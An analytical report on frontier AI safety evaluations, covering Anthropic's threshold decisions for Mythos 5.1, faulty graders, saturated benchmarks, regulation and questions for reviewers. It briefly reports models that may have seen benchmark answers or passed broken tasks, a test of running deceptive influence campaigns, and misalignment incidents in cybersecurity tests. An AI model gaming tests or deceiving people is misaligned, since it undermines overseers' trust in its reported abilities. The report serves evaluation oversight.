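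Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert), and none of them gave it a 4. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time.

A panel this small can easily miss an ability that only some users can draw out. If the model would give world-class help to one in four of the experts who might test it, the chance that none of ten experts would see it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With three experts, the chance is 42%.

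One exercise gave some contrary evidence. Five biologists with doctorates, paired with experts in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists still caught details that the model missed.

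That resembles the substitution for experts that CB-2 describes. But the specialists were not necessarily world leaders, and the teams only had to write a plan. Five teams are also too few to settle the question. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

Anthropic based its decision on four weaknesses: the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the scientific literature, and gave overconfident technical estimates. The experts mostly tested an earlier version without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects these weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. The experts may therefore have underrated the released model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model, but acknowledged that the difference between versions modestly reduced its confidence.

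The outside reviewers who criticised the RNA budget agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the finding depended heavily on subjective work by a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. They were more concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its evidence on these weapons, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research. They proposed letting an outside assessor see all the unpublished data and publish a conclusion.

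Anthropic also limited the harm a mistaken finding could do by giving the public version the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5. These are stricter than the safeguards on weaker models such as Opus 5. Vetted life scientists can use the model with looser safeguards, so the finding matters most for their use of it.

### What Anthropic did with tests it doubted

In one biology test, a model must design pieces of DNA that would get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic wrote that the test's grader may exclude valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten viruses, while the threshold for even low concern was all ten. Without the grader's error rates, nobody can tell whether that score is too high or too low. Those rates are unusually hard to measure because checking a design directly would mean building the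 virus. Anthropic reported the result for completeness and plans to drop the test.

A software update also changed scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic considers differences of this size meaningless, and both models score far above the experts' average. Because Anthropic published both sets of results, readers can see that a gap of three or four points is little evidence that one model is better.

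In one test, the model has to run an influence campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, dealing with obstacles such as banned accounts. Anthropic uses a version of the model without the usual safety training and reports the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

| Model | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming social divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
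| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its higher threshold for manipulation. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and win people's trust and change their beliefs without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could not separate models near the threshold. And Claude simulated the targets, so success doesn't show that a model can persuade real people.

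Both reasons are sound, but they only weaken the evidence that the model is dangerous and provide no evidence that it is safe. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability still has to decide how to act, and Anthropic has not always been consistent. When it was unsure whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, it acted as if the model had. For influence campaigns, it said it was continuing to improve its protections while it built a more realistic test, and noted that the fully trained model refused these tasks. OpenAI tightened security when it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. A consistent rule would apply the higher tier's safeguards until a better test showed that the model didn't need them.

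For AI research, Anthropic skipped its older automated tests because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It relied instead on its staff's experience with Mythos 5.1, internal measures of the speed of its research, and an index of overall capability. Staff who use a model every day can notice failings that a short test misses, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Anthropic has also kept many of the internal measures private. The index uses benchmark scores, so flaws in the benchmarks can distort it. METR's outside tests supported the conclusion that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers.

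Anthropic kept much the same arrangement when it released the next versions in November. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version again has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations must apply to use the other version. The conclusion about AI research remained disputed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) headed the section on it "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

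### Is an overall judgement better than a pass mark?

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 to put less weight on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. It now also publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models together.

Relying on an overall judgement instead of a pass mark can be a sensible response to weak tests. A biased grader can put a dangerous model below the pass mark, and a saturated test can put every new model above it. An overall judgement can take account of these faults and of evidence that has no score, such as an expert's observation that the model repeats the same design however people prompt it. It also allows a developer to become more cautious when no model has crossed a set threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate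 of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

The change also makes it easier to explain away an unwelcome result. If a developer hasn't said in advance what evidence would change its mind, it can call a test insufficient once a model passes. Developers can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

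According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold had earlier focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the earlier wording would have made its next decision harder to defend. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and still placed it below CB-2.

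On this evidence, a model now has to be more capable before Anthropic declares that it has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic also applies stricter safeguards to models that fall short of it. This is reasonable as long as the company keeps adding safeguards when in doubt, but outsiders have to trust it to do so. A less careful company could use the same kind of policy to justify almost any release.

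One proposal would keep the flexibility and restore some commitment. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic already adds protections before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It suggests keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on how far a model removes specific obstacles to making a weapon. A developer could then choose a safeguard for each level in advance, without basing every decision on one score.

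### Do other developers report audits of their tests?

OpenAI has published detailed audits of two coding benchmarks. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider how robust each test is, but it can do so without publishing an audit. OpenAI's audits have not always covered the tests behind its safety decisions. OpenAI still used the uncorrected version of CVE-Bench to judge the hacking ability of GPT-5.5 Instant. It was more careful with Astra, and set aside a perfect score on ExploitBench because the model might have seen the answers.

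The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with alert levels meant to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous ability. This provides a margin for error, but the company can choose the right margin only if it knows how far each test understates a model's skill. Knowing this matters especially for Google DeepMind because its biological testing relied more on benchmarks than Anthropic's or OpenAI's did, according to Epoch AI's 2025 review.

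### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets the most direct requirements for test quality. Developers that sign it must show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as guidance from the government network NAAIMES notes. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself, so a test with a faulty grader lacks it. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions, which is in doubt for written biology tests. Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the test and get a consistent result.

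The code also requires developers to test a model hard enough to draw out the capabilities a realistic attacker could, and in many cases to involve independent evaluators. It doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about how many broken tasks are acceptable.

California's law, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds, take account of recognised standards, and use outside assessors. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders took part. They don't have to show that a benchmark's tasks are sound. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban might cover a company that cited a score it knew to be wrong, but it would be harder to apply to one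 that had never checked the benchmark. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

The main US guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST wrote the draft for technical staff who test models, and it covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results.

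NAAIMES built on that draft in July with more specific advice. It recommends that evaluators read test items themselves where possible, keep full records of what the model and any judging model wrote, and check those records for cheating and misunderstood instructions. It also recommends improving prompts and settings on one set of tasks and calculating the final score on another, because adjusting a set-up to particular tasks can inflate its score on them.

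This precaution makes the final score less precise on small benchmarks. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and the rest for the final score. A benchmark of 100 tasks would then have about 25 left for the final score. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% interval would be roughly 20 percentage points either side of the score, compared with 10 if all 100 tasks counted. NAAIMES says evaluators with a large set of tasks needn't follow these proportions.

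The guidance also leaves out much of the evidence that decided the Mythos 5.1 case. It covers automated tests but excludes expert assessments, trials of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. NIST has started to fill part of this gap with a draft on measuring how much models help people. It opened the draft to public comment from November 24 until February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

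Other official work deals with particular faults. NIST suggests that evaluators who can't publish their records should at least disclose their settings and how they looked for cheating. It also encourages them to share a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest hidden. A new NIST testing programme uses data that models haven't seen, but will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST's statistical work, AI 800-3, offers a more precise way to calculate the uncertainty in a score, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 models and three benchmarks.

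Secrecy can also make official testing hard to assess. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but didn't release the document or its measures (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework requires any checks on the tests themselves.

### What a decision-maker should ask for

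Anyone who approves a release, or reviews that approval, can ask the developer for six things. If time is short, the sample audit should come first, because it can reveal several kinds of fault at once and may take only a few days of expert work.

1. Ask for an expert review of randomly chosen passes and failures. OpenAI's re-audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that a strong model had trouble solving, so it was poorly suited to finding undeserved passes.

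2. Ask how often the grader rejects correct work and how often it accepts wrong work. Anthropic warned that its DNA screening test could err both ways, but gave no rate for either error.

3. Ask for the highest score that a perfect model could honestly reach, and compare it with the threshold. In the first version of FrontierMath, faults affected 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers. If those problems were impossible to pass, no model could have reached a threshold of 60%.

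4. Ask how the developer checked whether the model had seen or found the answers. OpenAI first suspected that GPT-5.2 had seen answers when it passed broken coding tasks.

5. Ask which version of the model the testers used, with what tools and safeguards, and whether its score was still rising when the budget ran out. A better scaffold alone raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite tenfold.

6. Ask for a published opinion from someone outside the company who has seen the unpublished evidence. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 weapons finding had only the public evidence, so they could say that the conclusion was plausible but couldn't check the experts' work behind it.
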